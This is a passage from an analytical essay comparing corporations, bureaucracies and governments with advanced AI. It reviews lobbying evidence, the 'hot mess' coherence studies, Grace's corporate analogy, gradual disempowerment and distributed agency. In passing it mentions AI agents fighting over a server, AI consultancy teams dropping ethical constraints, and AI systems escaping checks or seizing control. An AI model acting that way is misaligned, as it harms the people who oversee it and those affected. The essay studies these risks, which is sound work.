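Studies that include failed attempts find smaller returns. Brian Richter, Krislert Samphantharak and Jeffrey Timmons (2009) compared companies' lobbying with the taxes they paid a year later and estimated that an extra dollar of lobbying saved between 6 and 20 dollars in taxes. This comparison could mislead if companies lobby more when they expect a tax cut. Karam Kang (2016) examined proposed energy policies in the Congress of 2007–2008, including those that failed. Lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming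 law only very slightly, but so much money was at stake that the average return was still over 130 percent.

Close elections allow a cleaner test of campaign contributions, because luck largely decides who wins. Pat Akey (2015) found that after close special elections, shares of companies that had given to the winner did better than shares of companies that had given to the loser. Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch (2020) used a much larger set of elections and found no detectable benefit to companies that had backed the winner. Their result fits Ansolabehere and colleagues' view of contributions, but it isn't evidence about lobbying, where most of the money goes.

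Some corporate political spending is also hard to see. Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and colleagues (2020) found that the charitable foundations of large American companies gave more in the districts of members of Congress who mattered to the company. They estimated that 6.3 percent of corporate charity might be politically motivated, about two and a half times what the companies' political committees gave openly.

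For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 policy issues in Washington. They found that the side with more money won only slightly more often, and that the existing policy usually stayed in place. Money may matter more for keeping an advantage than for gaining one. If so, Ardley's lobbyists would find it easier to defend the accuracy standard than to get it passed, and a study of new laws alone would miss most of what they did.

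These studies measure profit, which is a means to power but not the same thing. No estimate shows how often companies use one government favour to win the next, as Ardley did when it used its rivals' weakness to buy them. Companies also have a reason to spend too little on influence, even when it is cheap. A tax break for an industry helps every company in it, so each would rather let its competitors pay the lobbyists. A single agent in charge of the whole industry would not have this problem.

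### Whether bureaus maximize their budgets

Niskanen's model predicts that a bureau whose head wants the largest possible budget will produce up to twice what its legislature would choose. Economists have found this hard to test because nobody can directly observe how much a legislature would have wanted at the true cost.

Many studies compared public and private providers of the same service. Dennis Mueller's textbook *Public Choice III* (2003) lists 71 such comparisons, and private providers were more efficient in 56 of them. But Germà Bel, Xavier Fageda and Mildred Warner (2010) later combined studies of water supply and rubbish collection and found no systematic saving from private production. A bureau in Niskanen's model can also produce too much without wasting anything, so evidence that a hospital is wasteful does little to show whether there are too many hospitals.

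Other researchers tested the assumption about motives. Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap (1989) found little evidence that federal employees' pay rose faster when their agencies grew, so officials seem to gain less from growth than Niskanen supposed. Julie Dolan (2002) compared senior American officials with the general public and found that the officials wanted less government spending in most areas, though they may still have wanted more for their own offices.

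Patrick Dunleavy argued in 1991 that senior officials would rather have interesting work close to ministers than manage a large staff. Britain was then moving most of its civil servants from central departments to separate agencies. Officials who wanted the largest possible department should have opposed this, but many senior officials went along with it. The evidence is compatible with Allison's milder account, in which budgets grow gradually as much from habit as from ambition.

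### Sixty entities ranked for intelligence and coherence

An organization might seek survival, influence or budgets, but there is very little data on whether it seeks anything consistently. The best-known attempt to measure this is *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, which Jascha Sohl-Dickstein published in 2023 when he was an AI researcher at Google. He noticed that many arguments about AI risk assume a very intelligent machine will also pursue one goal with great consistency. People seemed to him to be a counterexample, since they are the cleverest animals and often undermine their own plans. He proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

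To test this, he recruited 14 acquaintances with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. One listed machine-learning models, another non-human organisms, a third well-known people, and a fourth institutions such as companies, governments and charities, for a total of 60 entities. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. One of the five had also made a list. No participant knew the hypothesis, and each ranker received the entities in random order.

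Sohl-Dickstein then averaged the ranks. Organizations that some people judged smarter were, on average, judged less coherent by others. The same was true among living creatures and among machine-learning models.

The raters broadly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein warned that they might have interpreted the coherence question differently from one another. The question asked how well one fixed goal could explain the entity's behaviour, how well that behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. A university may teach, do research, run a hospital and own a football team without any of these interfering with the others. It would score badly on having one goal and well on not undermining itself. A rater who thought mainly about the number of goals would rank large organizations low on coherence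 simply because they do many things.

Sohl-Dickstein also raised the possibility that we find it harder to see the purpose behind a clever agent's actions. A company that closes a profitable branch may seem confused to outsiders, even if its directors know that the lease is about to become unaffordable. Comparisons between organizations and people are weaker still, because at least one rater ranked every organization as more intelligent than every person, reasoning that organizations consist of people.

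The survey therefore measures what a small group of similar people believed in 2023. It is reasonable evidence that informed observers don't see large institutions as single-minded, but weak evidence of how those institutions behave, because nobody looked at their decisions.

### Incoherence as inconsistent error

Sohl-Dickstein later moved to Anthropic and worked with others on a measure that doesn't rely on opinion. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, borrowed it from statistics, where the average squared error of a series of answers divides into two parts:

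error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their own average. Incoherence here is variance divided by error, so it runs from 0, when every mistake is the same, to 1, when the mistakes scatter around the right answer.

Suppose a bakery branch needs 100 sacks of flour a week, and three managers order for it in turn:

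| Manager | Orders | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Always 104 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Ben | 96 or 104, equally often | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| Carla | 99 or 101, equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Alice may be ordering too much on purpose, perhaps to sell the surplus, and we can predict that she will do it again. Ben is careless. Carla is the best of the three, but she has the same incoherence as Ben, because the measure depends on the kind of errors somebody makes and not on their size.

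Hägele and colleagues applied the measure to AI models current in mid-2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. They gave each model each task at least 30 times. The tasks included difficult science questions, software repairs, and questions about whether the model would accept being switched off. Variance accounted for a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions.

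The effect of model size was mixed. In one family of models, the larger versions made fewer errors, both systematic (bias) and inconsistent (variance). Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and slightly less consistent on the hardest, though that second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably.

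The paper reprinted Sohl-Dickstein's rankings beside these results as further evidence that more intelligent systems are often less coherent. But the raters judged whether an entity has consistent goals, whereas the statistical measure concerns whether it makes the same mistake when it repeats a task. None of the new experiments involved a human organization.

Critics made a similar objection about AI, saying that the conclusions relied on the ordinary meaning of "incoherent" instead of the one being measured. A very capable system that fails rarely but unpredictably can score as highly incoherent and still pursue a harmful goal competently the rest of the time. A program that always gives the same wrong answer scores as perfectly coherent even though it has no goal. Some critics added that the abstract overstated the results on model size, since many of the larger models were more consistent.

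Hägele and colleagues accepted part of this and revised the paper and its accompanying blog post. The paper now calls the measure "error-incoherence", and the post describes its relationship with intelligence as "inconsistent". They kept the finding about long tasks, which they consider their most robust. They still argue that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, but warn that a badly chosen training goal could produce consistent errors.

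The measure would be hard to apply to a company's aims, because it requires a right answer to compare with, and there is none for how much of India the East India Company should have wanted. It works better for routine decisions, such as how much flour a branch needs. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein used the same division of error in *Noise* (2021), which describes an insurance company that asked several of its underwriters to price the same risks. The executives expected two underwriters' prices to differ by about 10 percent, but the typical difference was 55 percent.

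### Less coherent and more powerful

An incoherent organization is not necessarily weak. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that an entity might become more effective even as it becomes less coherent. He suggested that its effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share that serves a consistent aim.

Suppose the bakery starts with five people and 90 percent of their work serves the owner's aims, which amounts to the work of 4.5 people. Years later the chain has 2,000 staff, and only 40 percent of their work serves its adopted aims. The rest goes into rivalry between departments, unread reports and projects that a later director cancels. The 40 percent still amounts to the work of 800 people, so the chain is much less coherent than the original shop but nearly 180 times as capable. Its incoherence does little to help a small shop that has to compete with it.

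The calculation treats the other 60 percent as merely wasted. If departments undo one another's work, growth could make the company weaker. But departments with different aims can also agree on means. The bakery's marketing director may want famous brands and its property director large shops, and they may fight over every budget, but both want the company to have more money. Similarly, the East India Company's directors, governors and officers disagreed about conquest for decades, but nearly all of them wanted the revenue of Bengal.

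Measuring how often organizations lose coherence as they gain power would require tracking both in the same organizations over many years. Sohl-Dickstein proposed estimating the share of an organization's money, staff or time that goes to activities unconnected with its mission. That would replace the raters' impressions with accounts and timesheets, but researchers would still have to decide which activities serve the mission. For example, a charity that spends a third of its time on fundraising may be neglecting its mission, or it may need the money to carry it out.

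## What the record of organizations implies for AI risk

Organizations have pursued goals of their own for centuries, and a few have become very powerful, yet none has wiped out humanity or taken permanent control of it. Grace built an argument on this in her 2022 essay, where she set out the usual case for AI catastrophe in three steps, then repeated it with "corporation" in place of "AI system".

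### The case for catastrophe, rewritten for corporations

The first step in the argument for AI risk is that any superhuman system is likely to be goal-directed. People will pay for systems that take an objective and achieve it, and a system whose choices contradict one another has a reason to make them more consistent. Both points seem to apply to companies, since investors want companies that pursue profit, and a company that makes contradictory choices loses money.

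According to the second step, the system's goals will probably be about as bad for humanity as an empty universe. Most goals give their owner some reason to want control of everything. Useful goals that are also safe are hard to find, while goals that are useful for a while and disastrous later, such as Grace's example "maximize company revenue", are easy to find. It is also hard to give an AI system exactly the goal one has in mind, and the same may be true of large companies.

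The third step of the argument is that systems with bad goals could take control of the future from humans. They might do it quickly, through decisive technology or better scheming, or slowly, by accumulating resources. A large corporation can do things far beyond any individual, so it ought to be able to take control in these ways too.

Grace argues that if the case for existential risk from AI were sound as it stands, corporations should be leading us to catastrophe. She thinks the case identifies real problems with corporations, but that we don't generally regard those problems as existential threats. She expects the reply that people inside corporations can rein them in, or that corporations aren't clever or coherent enough to be that dangerous. In that case, she says, the argument about AI has to mention these properties, since they separate the dangerous system from the tolerable one.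 Existential risk from AI still seems to her a reasonable concern, but she can't see how anyone would find it overwhelmingly likely.

The first two steps do look weaker for companies than they sound. Grace distinguishes a system that always does whatever best serves its goal from what she calls a pseudo-agent, which pushes towards a goal without taking every opportunity to reach it. The bakery chain opens branches and advertises to win more customers, but it doesn't consider poisoning its rivals' flour, even if that would work. Observers who ranked institutions for coherence saw the large ones in much the same way. But Grace suspects that AI systems might be pseudo-agents as well. She imagines some that use forecasts and strategic plans to try to make Walmart as profitable as possible, but never consider manipulating everybody's brains. So a defender of the case for AI risk can't use coherence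 alone to distinguish AI systems from companies without showing that AI systems will have more of it.

### What companies lack

The third step fails more clearly, and most replies to arguments like Grace's focus on it. Arbital agrees that corporations have a good deal in common with advanced AI. Because they consist of people, they can reason about almost any subject, model human psychology, deceive, and understand how power would help them. But they mostly can't think better than their best members about a problem that one mind has to hold all at once. Arbital's example is a company the size of Microsoft trying to play Go in 2010. It could find its strongest player and play at about that person's level, but it could not have beaten the world champion.

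Some companies have pooled their staff's predictions by letting them bet on a project's outcome, but nobody has a comparable method for pooling their strategic judgement. One person can often see a better plan than the one the company is following, and in Arbital's view many corporations are worse at strategy than their own chief executives. Companies also do little to improve their own thinking, and they cannot redesign their staff's brains. Managers rarely set up betting markets, perhaps because the results would embarrass them, and efforts to reform how a company makes decisions tend to produce more bureaucracy.

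The people inside a company also have interests of their own, which can restrain what it does. Suppose Ardley's managing director could secure the last third of the water-meter market by having a rival's chief executive murdered. The shareholders would collect most of the profit, while she would risk prison. According to Arbital, even tobacco executives would presumably have balked at a plan that killed them too. A company that did behave this way would face governments, other companies of equal size and an opinionated public, all made up of people who think as fast as its own.

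Arbital contrasts this with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It might rewrite its own algorithms, run much faster than a brain, and enlarge a single mind instead of hiring more people who have to talk to one another. It could make copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. If its makers were two months ahead of the next laboratory, it might use those months, a very long time at its speed, to get so far ahead that no rival could restrain it.

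These differences correspond to a distinction in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* between three kinds of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence does what a person can do but much faster, collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds, and quality superintelligence thinks thoughts that people can't. The introductory website AISafety.info places corporations closest to the collective kind, though Bostrom reserved the term for systems far more powerful than any existing group. A company can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, but it can't write an operating system in a minute, however many programmers it hires. Ten thousand average physicists would probably not have come up with general relativity. Hanson's description of large organizations as "superintelligent" is therefore true of their collective ability but misleading about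 their speed and quality.

Two researchers who replied to Grace soon after her essay appeared expect people to keep building more capable AI systems until some could overpower humanity. They see no clear way for a corporation to reach that point, because it employs too few people. Walmart has about two million staff, or roughly one in four thousand people worldwide. A company could be more dangerous than its size suggests if its members worked together extremely well, but they only partly share its aims and are hard to coordinate.

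Some of the possibilities Arbital listed have since become real. The Navier–Stokes team, for instance, relied on both copying and speed. But copying has not brought perfect cooperation, as the three agents that fought over Anthropic's server showed. Copies with different instructions had different interests, as two branch managers with the same training might.

The list therefore answers Grace's challenge, but the case for AI risk now needs the premise that AI systems will combine speed, quality and cooperation to a degree that lets them escape the checks that hold companies back. This is an empirical forecast that could be false of one generation of AI systems and true of the next. Arbital also objects to using corporations as a reassurance at all, because one powerful thing turning out to be bearable is little evidence that a different one will be.

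### Governments as the fairer comparison

The American and Chinese governments are more powerful than any corporation. They have armies and far more money and staff. Anybody who worries most about the most capable AI systems should compare them with governments, whose record is much worse than that of corporations.

States have fought wars that killed tens of millions of people and, as in Nazi Germany, have organized genocide. Several have built nuclear arsenals that could destroy much of civilization, and have apparently come close to using them more than once. Grace doubts that an AI system would rapidly destroy the world partly because "no other entity has ever done that". Governments have not done it either, but for about eighty years some have had the power to do something close to it.

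Another reason companies look so harmless is that governments restrain them. No state would let a company like Walmart keep warheads. The East India Company, which had an army and little effective oversight, conquered much of the Indian subcontinent. The corporate record may therefore be evidence of how companies behave when something stronger supervises them, and people who fear advanced AI doubt that humans could remain the stronger party.

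The record also offers some reassurance. No government has ever ruled everyone, none has lasted forever, and rival states of similar strength have usually stopped the most aggressive ones eventually. Whether several AI systems would restrain one another similarly depends on how evenly matched they are and whether they have more to gain from fighting or from dividing resources among themselves.

### How much a clean record proves

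Suppose that 300 organizations in the past century were large enough to matter, and that none of them caused an existential catastrophe. How small does this make the risk? Assume that each had the same chance p of causing one in a century, independently of the others. The chance of a clean record is then

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

If the risk per organization per century were 1 percent, the probability of the record we have would be about 5 percent. A higher risk would make that record even less likely, so we can say with 95 percent confidence that the risk was no more than about 1 percent.

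If 300 organizations each have a 1 percent risk of causing a catastrophe in the next century, the expected number of catastrophes is three. The table gives the results for other values of p.

| Risk per organization per century | Expected catastrophes among 300 | Chance of a century without any |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percent | 0.03 | 97 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 0.3 | 74 percent |
| 0.3 percent | 0.9 | 41 percent |
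| 1 percent | 3 | 5 percent |
| 2 percent | 6 | 0.2 percent |

The record is easily consistent with a risk of 0.1 percent each, which would still give about a one in four chance of a catastrophe in the next hundred years. It makes the last row very hard to believe. The record therefore counts against an argument that implies near-certain doom from corporations, as Grace says, but it is compatible with one that implies a substantial risk.

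Counting more organizations lowers the limit on the risk from each one, but not the limit on their total risk. With 3,000 organizations, the limit on each falls to about 0.1 percent, but the record would still be compatible with three expected catastrophes, because there are ten times as many organizations to cause them. Only a longer record lowers the limit on the total. Five centuries without a catastrophe would reduce it to 0.6 expected catastrophes per century if organizations had been equally dangerous throughout, but nobody in 1600 had the means to end civilization.

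The record is much shorter for nuclear-armed states. The nine countries that now have nuclear weapons have had them for a combined total of about 500 years. By the same reasoning, each country's risk of starting a war that destroys civilization could have been as high as 0.6 percent a year, or about 45 percent over a century. The actual risk may be far lower, but the clean record alone can't rule out one that high. Historians' studies of particular crises are more informative.

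The calculation also assumes that the risks are independent and that next century's organizations will resemble last century's. The first assumption can fail when rival states drag one another into the same war, and the second may fail for organizations staffed mainly by AI agents.

Another difficulty is that a destroyed world leaves no record. If a thousand planets faced the risk in the fourth row of the table and another thousand faced the risk in the first, then after a century about 50 of the dangerous planets and 970 of the safer ones would still have historians. All of those historians would report that no organization had ever caused a catastrophe. On one view, the report is worthless as evidence because nobody could have written a different one. On another, a historian who doesn't know which kind of planet she is on should bet on the safer kind, because most surviving historians live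 there. Philosophers disagree about which view is right.

Survivorship bias is worst for extinction, because no one would be left to record it. People who had permanently lost control of their future might still be around to write about it, and survivors of a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would be too. We can use the frequency of those smaller disasters as evidence, and governments' record on them isn't reassuring.

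### Institutions that need people

Most of the reassuring differences exist because organizations consist of people. Staff can refuse, leak, resign or drag their feet. They can only think so fast, which limits how fast the organization can act, and they want roughly what other people want. When Ardley's managing director wanted to drive out her last rivals, all three of her offices held her back. If AI agents did the work of those offices, she might meet no resistance. AI consultancy teams have dropped ethical constraints that a single agent would have raised, which suggests that the resistance could disappear without anyone asking for that.

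*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this worry to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well, though far from perfectly, and gives two reasons. People steer these systems explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott or choose what to buy. The systems also depend on people to function, which keeps them responsive to what people want even without explicit demands. The second influence is easy to overlook because we have never seen a society without it.

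Their example is coffee, like the one at the start of this comparison. People in rich countries can reliably buy it because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn a living and customers have earned money to spend. In the United States, consumer spending is around 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of income has gone to workers for over a century. In such an economy, people mostly make things for other people. If AI does the work, people lose their wages and, with them, their main source of influence as consumers.

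According to Kulveit and colleagues, people could lose control to AI without anyone intending it. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision will be slower than one that doesn't, and will lose business to it. This is the selection process Alchian described, acting on how much control companies leave to people. Companies also have an incentive to stop training people for work that machines may soon do, so the skills decline before the machines arrive. Rules on minimum wages, safety and working hours make employees more expensive, while few such rules add to the cost of AI systems.

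The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps on dividends or a state income, but their share in economic decisions shrinks towards nothing. Measured growth could stay high throughout. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities, even though the economy is very rich.

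The argument also applies to states, because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. A state whose revenue comes from AI companies would need its citizens less. It might also come to see them as a nuisance, since people without jobs would have the time and a strong financial motive to campaign for larger payments. Rulers also depend on soldiers to obey orders. In February 1917 the Tsar lost his throne after the troops in Petrograd joined the crowds he had ordered them to suppress. A ruler with automated forces would not face that risk.

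The three systems could weaken one another. People who lose economic power may hope to keep their position through politics, but the companies that gain from automation will have more money for lobbying and shaping public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. Carlsmith puts more hope in getting individual AI systems right.

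The historical part of this argument is less certain than Duvenaud's remark suggests. Slave-owners needed their slaves, and the East India Company needed Bengal's farmers, yet it kept collecting their taxes during a famine. Being needed gives people some bargaining power only if they can withhold their work. Modern states also spend a great deal on pensioners, who no longer work, although pensioners vote and have relatives who work. The need for labour is probably one of several things that protect people, and nobody has measured how much it contributes.

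Oil states are the nearest existing test of how a government treats people it doesn't need. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI models, compares a future government that lives on AI revenue with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which depend heavily on oil. It claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty because the state has no incentive to look after them. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich and provide many services to their citizens, though they give them little say in government. If these two countries are a guide, people the state doesn't need might live well for as long as it suited their rulers, which is closer to relative disempowerment than to destitution.

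### Who would still be in control

The economist Tyler Cowen called the paper one of the smarter arguments he had seen but was far from convinced. In *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), on Marginal Revolution, he points out that any single person has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, yet societies hardly ever unite against someone who isn't a criminal. He sees no reason to expect AI systems in China and America to collude against humans when rich people don't collude across borders. Because cheap models are spreading quickly, he expects decentralized ownership and "checks and balances forever".

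Cowen's point about collusion is a good reply to scenarios that involve coordinated power-seeking, which Kulveit and colleagues explicitly do not assume. A thousand companies can each replace their accountants to save money without colluding. Cowen's point about ownership is more serious, because if many people own AI systems that earn money for them, they keep some influence after their wages disappear.

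Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, they are easy to copy, so competition may push their wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever remained. Superhuman AI advisers could invest on people's behalf. Davidson agrees that most people might lose out, because a small fraction own most of the capital, but a few humans would still hold power.

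Davidson then asks how the last few people with power would lose it. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If their AI systems are truthful and loyal, the systems will warn them, and a few dozen people who deal with one another repeatedly can usually reach an agreement. He guesses that a scenario in which researchers solve technical alignment but every human still loses power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He adds that a gradual process gives people time to respond.

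Duvenaud answers that people can't always avoid a disaster they see coming. Many saw the First World War approaching, and everyone in a growing company can watch it become more bureaucratic. He also doubts that powerful organizations will let ordinary people have AI systems that are entirely on the user's side, since a government would hardly want such a system to help plan an effective protest against it. He grants that good advice from AI is the best reason for hope, but says it isn't clear whether it will outweigh these problems.

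Other defenders of the thesis question whether the people nominally in charge control large organizations even now. British tax officials collect revenue in the King's name, but he has little say in how much they collect or where it goes. An AI system loyal to a ministry might treat its minister the same way. Critics answer that English kings lost their power through open conflict, in which Parliament executed one and drove out another. The comparison may therefore predict a similar struggle, at least until the first few holders of power have lost.

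Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more generally to scenarios in which each change speeds up the next and meets little resistance, such as those of Kulveit and colleagues and of the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes a slow build-up of smaller harms. Jedlička finds it implausible that societies would slide into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People act on what they expect, just as depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of AI might lead to strikes, bans or political upheaval long before any system became capable enough to justify it, and the results could differ from country to country. Such reactions make a smooth decline less likely without making a good outcome more likely, because Jedlička expects the upheavals to be among the most serious consequences.

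Davidson's objection seems to me the strongest of these, and it removes much of the reassurance that organizations offered. The corporations Grace describes were tolerable partly because thousands of ordinary people had to go along with them. If AI staff let a few dozen owners run organizations without that consent, those organizations would be more like the bakery, with a planner at the top, but on the scale of a state.

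### What anyone has measured so far

The evidence from 2026 concerns the early steps in this process. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports that an MIT study of more than 20 companies found employees moving into supervisory roles. This fits the start of the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but it also fits ordinary automation, in which a weaver becomes a loom supervisor. The wider loss of influence is still a future possibility, and nobody has measured it.

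*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the 27 European Union countries using national accounts and tax data from 2023. In its baseline version, automation raises output and wages but lowers workers' share of total income. The lower share hurts government budgets because European countries tax work more heavily than capital.

A made-up example shows how this might change whom a government depends on. Suppose national income is 100, of which workers earn 60 and owners of capital 40, and the government taxes wages at 40 percent and capital income at 20 percent. It collects 24 from workers and 8 from owners, a total of 32. If the workers' share falls to 40, it collects 16 and 12, a total of 28. It could make up the missing 4 by raising the tax on capital to about 27 percent. Half of its revenue would then come from work, down from three quarters. Ministers who made this sensible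 change would not intend to abandon their voters, but they would have a little less reason to fear a general strike and a little more reason to fear that owners might leave.

Workers in the model are still better off if their wages rise while their share of income falls, so a country's labor share can fall to some extent without anyone suffering. The economist Roger Myerson is more worried about power. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that higher productivity could come with a global concentration of power that undermines vital political institutions, unless societies take care to strengthen their local foundations. He describes such predictions, including his own, as informed speculation.

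*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, suggests that the original scenario skipped a stage. Before people compete with independent AI agents, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If a team's output reflects the assistant's values more than those of its human members, and such teams still outperform people working alone, important work could drift away from human values even while a person signs every document. Following an assistant's advice does not necessarily cause this drift, since the advice may be what the employee would have wanted.

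When an organization relies on AI systems, whether people could reverse that reliance matters more than who formally holds authority. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organization may have the legal right and physical means to switch off an AI system but be unable to do so because it has no other way to run its payments or hospital wards. The paper suggests independent backup systems, staff who keep their expertise, and rehearsed transitions. An organization could test itself by running an ordinary working day without its AI systems. A bank that managed this could still run on human work, as the organizations in the historical record did.

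## Whether a test of one system's cognition misses distributed agency

The planning criterion applies to a "system", so its results depend on what counts as the system. An examiner who studies a language model on its own and finds no dangerous plans has learned little about a company that runs ten thousand copies of it. Critics therefore suspect that the criterion suits a single machine but would miss agency spread across many. Carlsmith's report answers part of this criticism, though much of the answer is in lists and footnotes.

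### A chief executive's job in four parts

Carlsmith does not assume that a planner's parts must themselves be planners. His example is a company that wants to automate its chief executive's long-term planning. One program predicts how a plan would affect the company's earnings. Another produces plans that the first program rates highly. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks for other programs. Together the four programs pursue higher earnings within the law, though none of them pursues that goal on its own.

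Suppose the bakery chain buys such a system. The planning program produces a thousand plans, including one to buy every flour mill in the region. The forecasting program rates this plan very highly because rival bakeries would then have to buy their flour from the chain. If the legal program passes it, the chain starts buying mills, though nobody told any of the programs to seek power. An examiner who tested each program separately would find a writer, a forecaster, a compliance checker and a scheduler, and might approve all four. To see what the combination does, she would have to run them together and give them a chance to gain control of something.

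Carlsmith notes that the system in his example plans because the company had it built to plan. Elsewhere he accepts that modular systems could also come to behave like agents through interactions that nobody anticipated. So the criterion covers teams of AI agents that people designed to plan and, in principle, teams that became planners by accident. Examiners would miss these teams if they applied the criterion only to their parts. The causal test of collective agency is one way to examine the whole team.

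### Companies that are only partly human

The criterion is harder to apply to organizations that mix people and machines. Carlsmith sets corporations aside as "human", but it is hard to say when that label stops fitting a company that is replacing its staff with AI. Suppose Ardley, the water-meter company, goes from 900 employees to three (a managing director, an engineer and a lawyer) while 5,000 AI agents do everything else.

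Whether Ardley's people can constrain what it does is a better test of whether it is still a human organization than how many of them there are. One of Carlsmith's footnotes suggests this test. Discussing people who do some of the work inside a modular AI system, he remarks that if a person's part doesn't meaningfully constrain the whole, it may make no difference whether a person or a machine does it. If Ardley's lawyer can stop a takeover by refusing to sign, she is a real constraint. If the agents can send the papers to another lawyer instead, Ardley is in effect an AI system that employs a few people. Carlsmith expects pressure toward the second case, because people slow down an otherwise fast system.

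The planning may also come from a person. Suppose a managing director wants to control the whole trade, and her AI agents are superb at persuasion and hacking but have no aims beyond the task in hand. The agents don't qualify as systems of concern because they do not plan to gain power, and she doesn't because she is human. Together they have all three of Carlsmith's properties. His argument is about AI systems that seek power in ways their designers did not intend, so it leaves out a director who wants the power herself. That scope is reasonable for a report on one particular danger, but it makes the criterion a poor way to identify dangerous organizations in general. The director is easier to catch than a planner inside a machine, because she can manage only so many agents, her instructions may leave traces, and the police have long experience of dealing with people.

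### Services instead of agents

Carlsmith was responding partly to Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, who proposed the Comprehensive AI Services model in 2019. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, summarize its central claim as being that superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from coordinating many services, each with a bounded task, than from a single agent. A drug company might order a literature review from one service, candidate molecules from another and a trial design from a third. An economy of such services could do things that no human organization can, even if none of the services had open-ended goals.

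If Drexler is right, people could have most of the benefits of advanced AI without building the kind of planner that Carlsmith fears. Carlsmith agrees that this would be a substantial comfort, but he thinks planners are too useful for people to do without. Selling a new product or running an experiment means choosing actions by their likely results, with little room for trial and error. A system that can't do this leaves the work to slower humans. He adds that many of Drexler's arguments concern agents that improve themselves or have unlimited goals, and his own definition requires neither.

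Specialization also has drawbacks. Carlsmith points out that people carry a phone even though its torch and camera are worse than the best separate ones. And a specialized system can be dangerous on its own, since one that was good only at breaking into computers and copying itself could spread very widely.

The best objection to finding Drexler's model reassuring is that somebody has to order the services and combine their results. If the drug company's director does this, the company resembles the bakery with its owner. If another program does it, that program is in effect Carlsmith's automated chief executive, and the limits on each service do not limit the system as a whole. The model is therefore safest where people still choose the aims and can follow what the services are doing.

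### General intelligence in pieces

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe much the same possibility as Drexler but treat it as a danger. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that can together do all these tasks although no single agent can.

One example is a group of agents that produces a report on a company's finances. A managing agent assigns a second agent to search for news and official filings, a third to extract the revenue and income figures from them, and a fourth to write code that analyses the trends. The manager then combines the results. The group has everything the job requires, although no single agent does.

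Tomašev and colleagues expect patchworks of agents mainly for economic reasons. The most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper specialists, and shared technical standards make it easier for agents to find and use one another. Some groups may work like firms and others like markets, with prices coordinating the agents. A network could gain general ability slowly, or suddenly if somebody introduced a better program for dividing work among existing agents. It might not need a manager if agents could buy skills from one another. Tomašev and colleagues worry that nobody would notice when a network became generally capable.

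People could belong to such a patchwork as suppliers. If the agents set the aims and hired humans only for narrow expert tasks or physical work, Tomašev and colleagues would still count the whole as AGI in a weaker sense. The Ardley that can replace its lawyer in an afternoon would fit.

They suggest watching for tasks that groups can do but single agents cannot, new collaborations that quickly produce new abilities, and stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. But these signs mostly measure capability, which is only one of Carlsmith's three properties. A website that connects thousands of freelancers can also get almost any job done, but it has no aims beyond those of its owners and customers. It would take something like the causal test to show that a cluster of agents was pursuing anything.

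It is also uncertain how long single agents will fall short. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours, but models have improved a great deal since. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind report, treats large collectives as one of four routes to superintelligence. The others are larger models, new kinds of AI, and systems that improve themselves, and several of these routes could operate at once. The report describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organizations of humans, so it treats organizations as a standard of comparison as well as a possible route.

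Genewein and colleagues also estimate how large such collectives could become. Better chips, more spending and more efficient programs have together raised the effective computing power available for AI about tenfold a year. If that continued for ten years, people could run ten billion copies of a model for every copy they can run today, which is more copies than there are human beings. Genewein and colleagues stress that each part of this estimate is uncertain and that the trend may slow.

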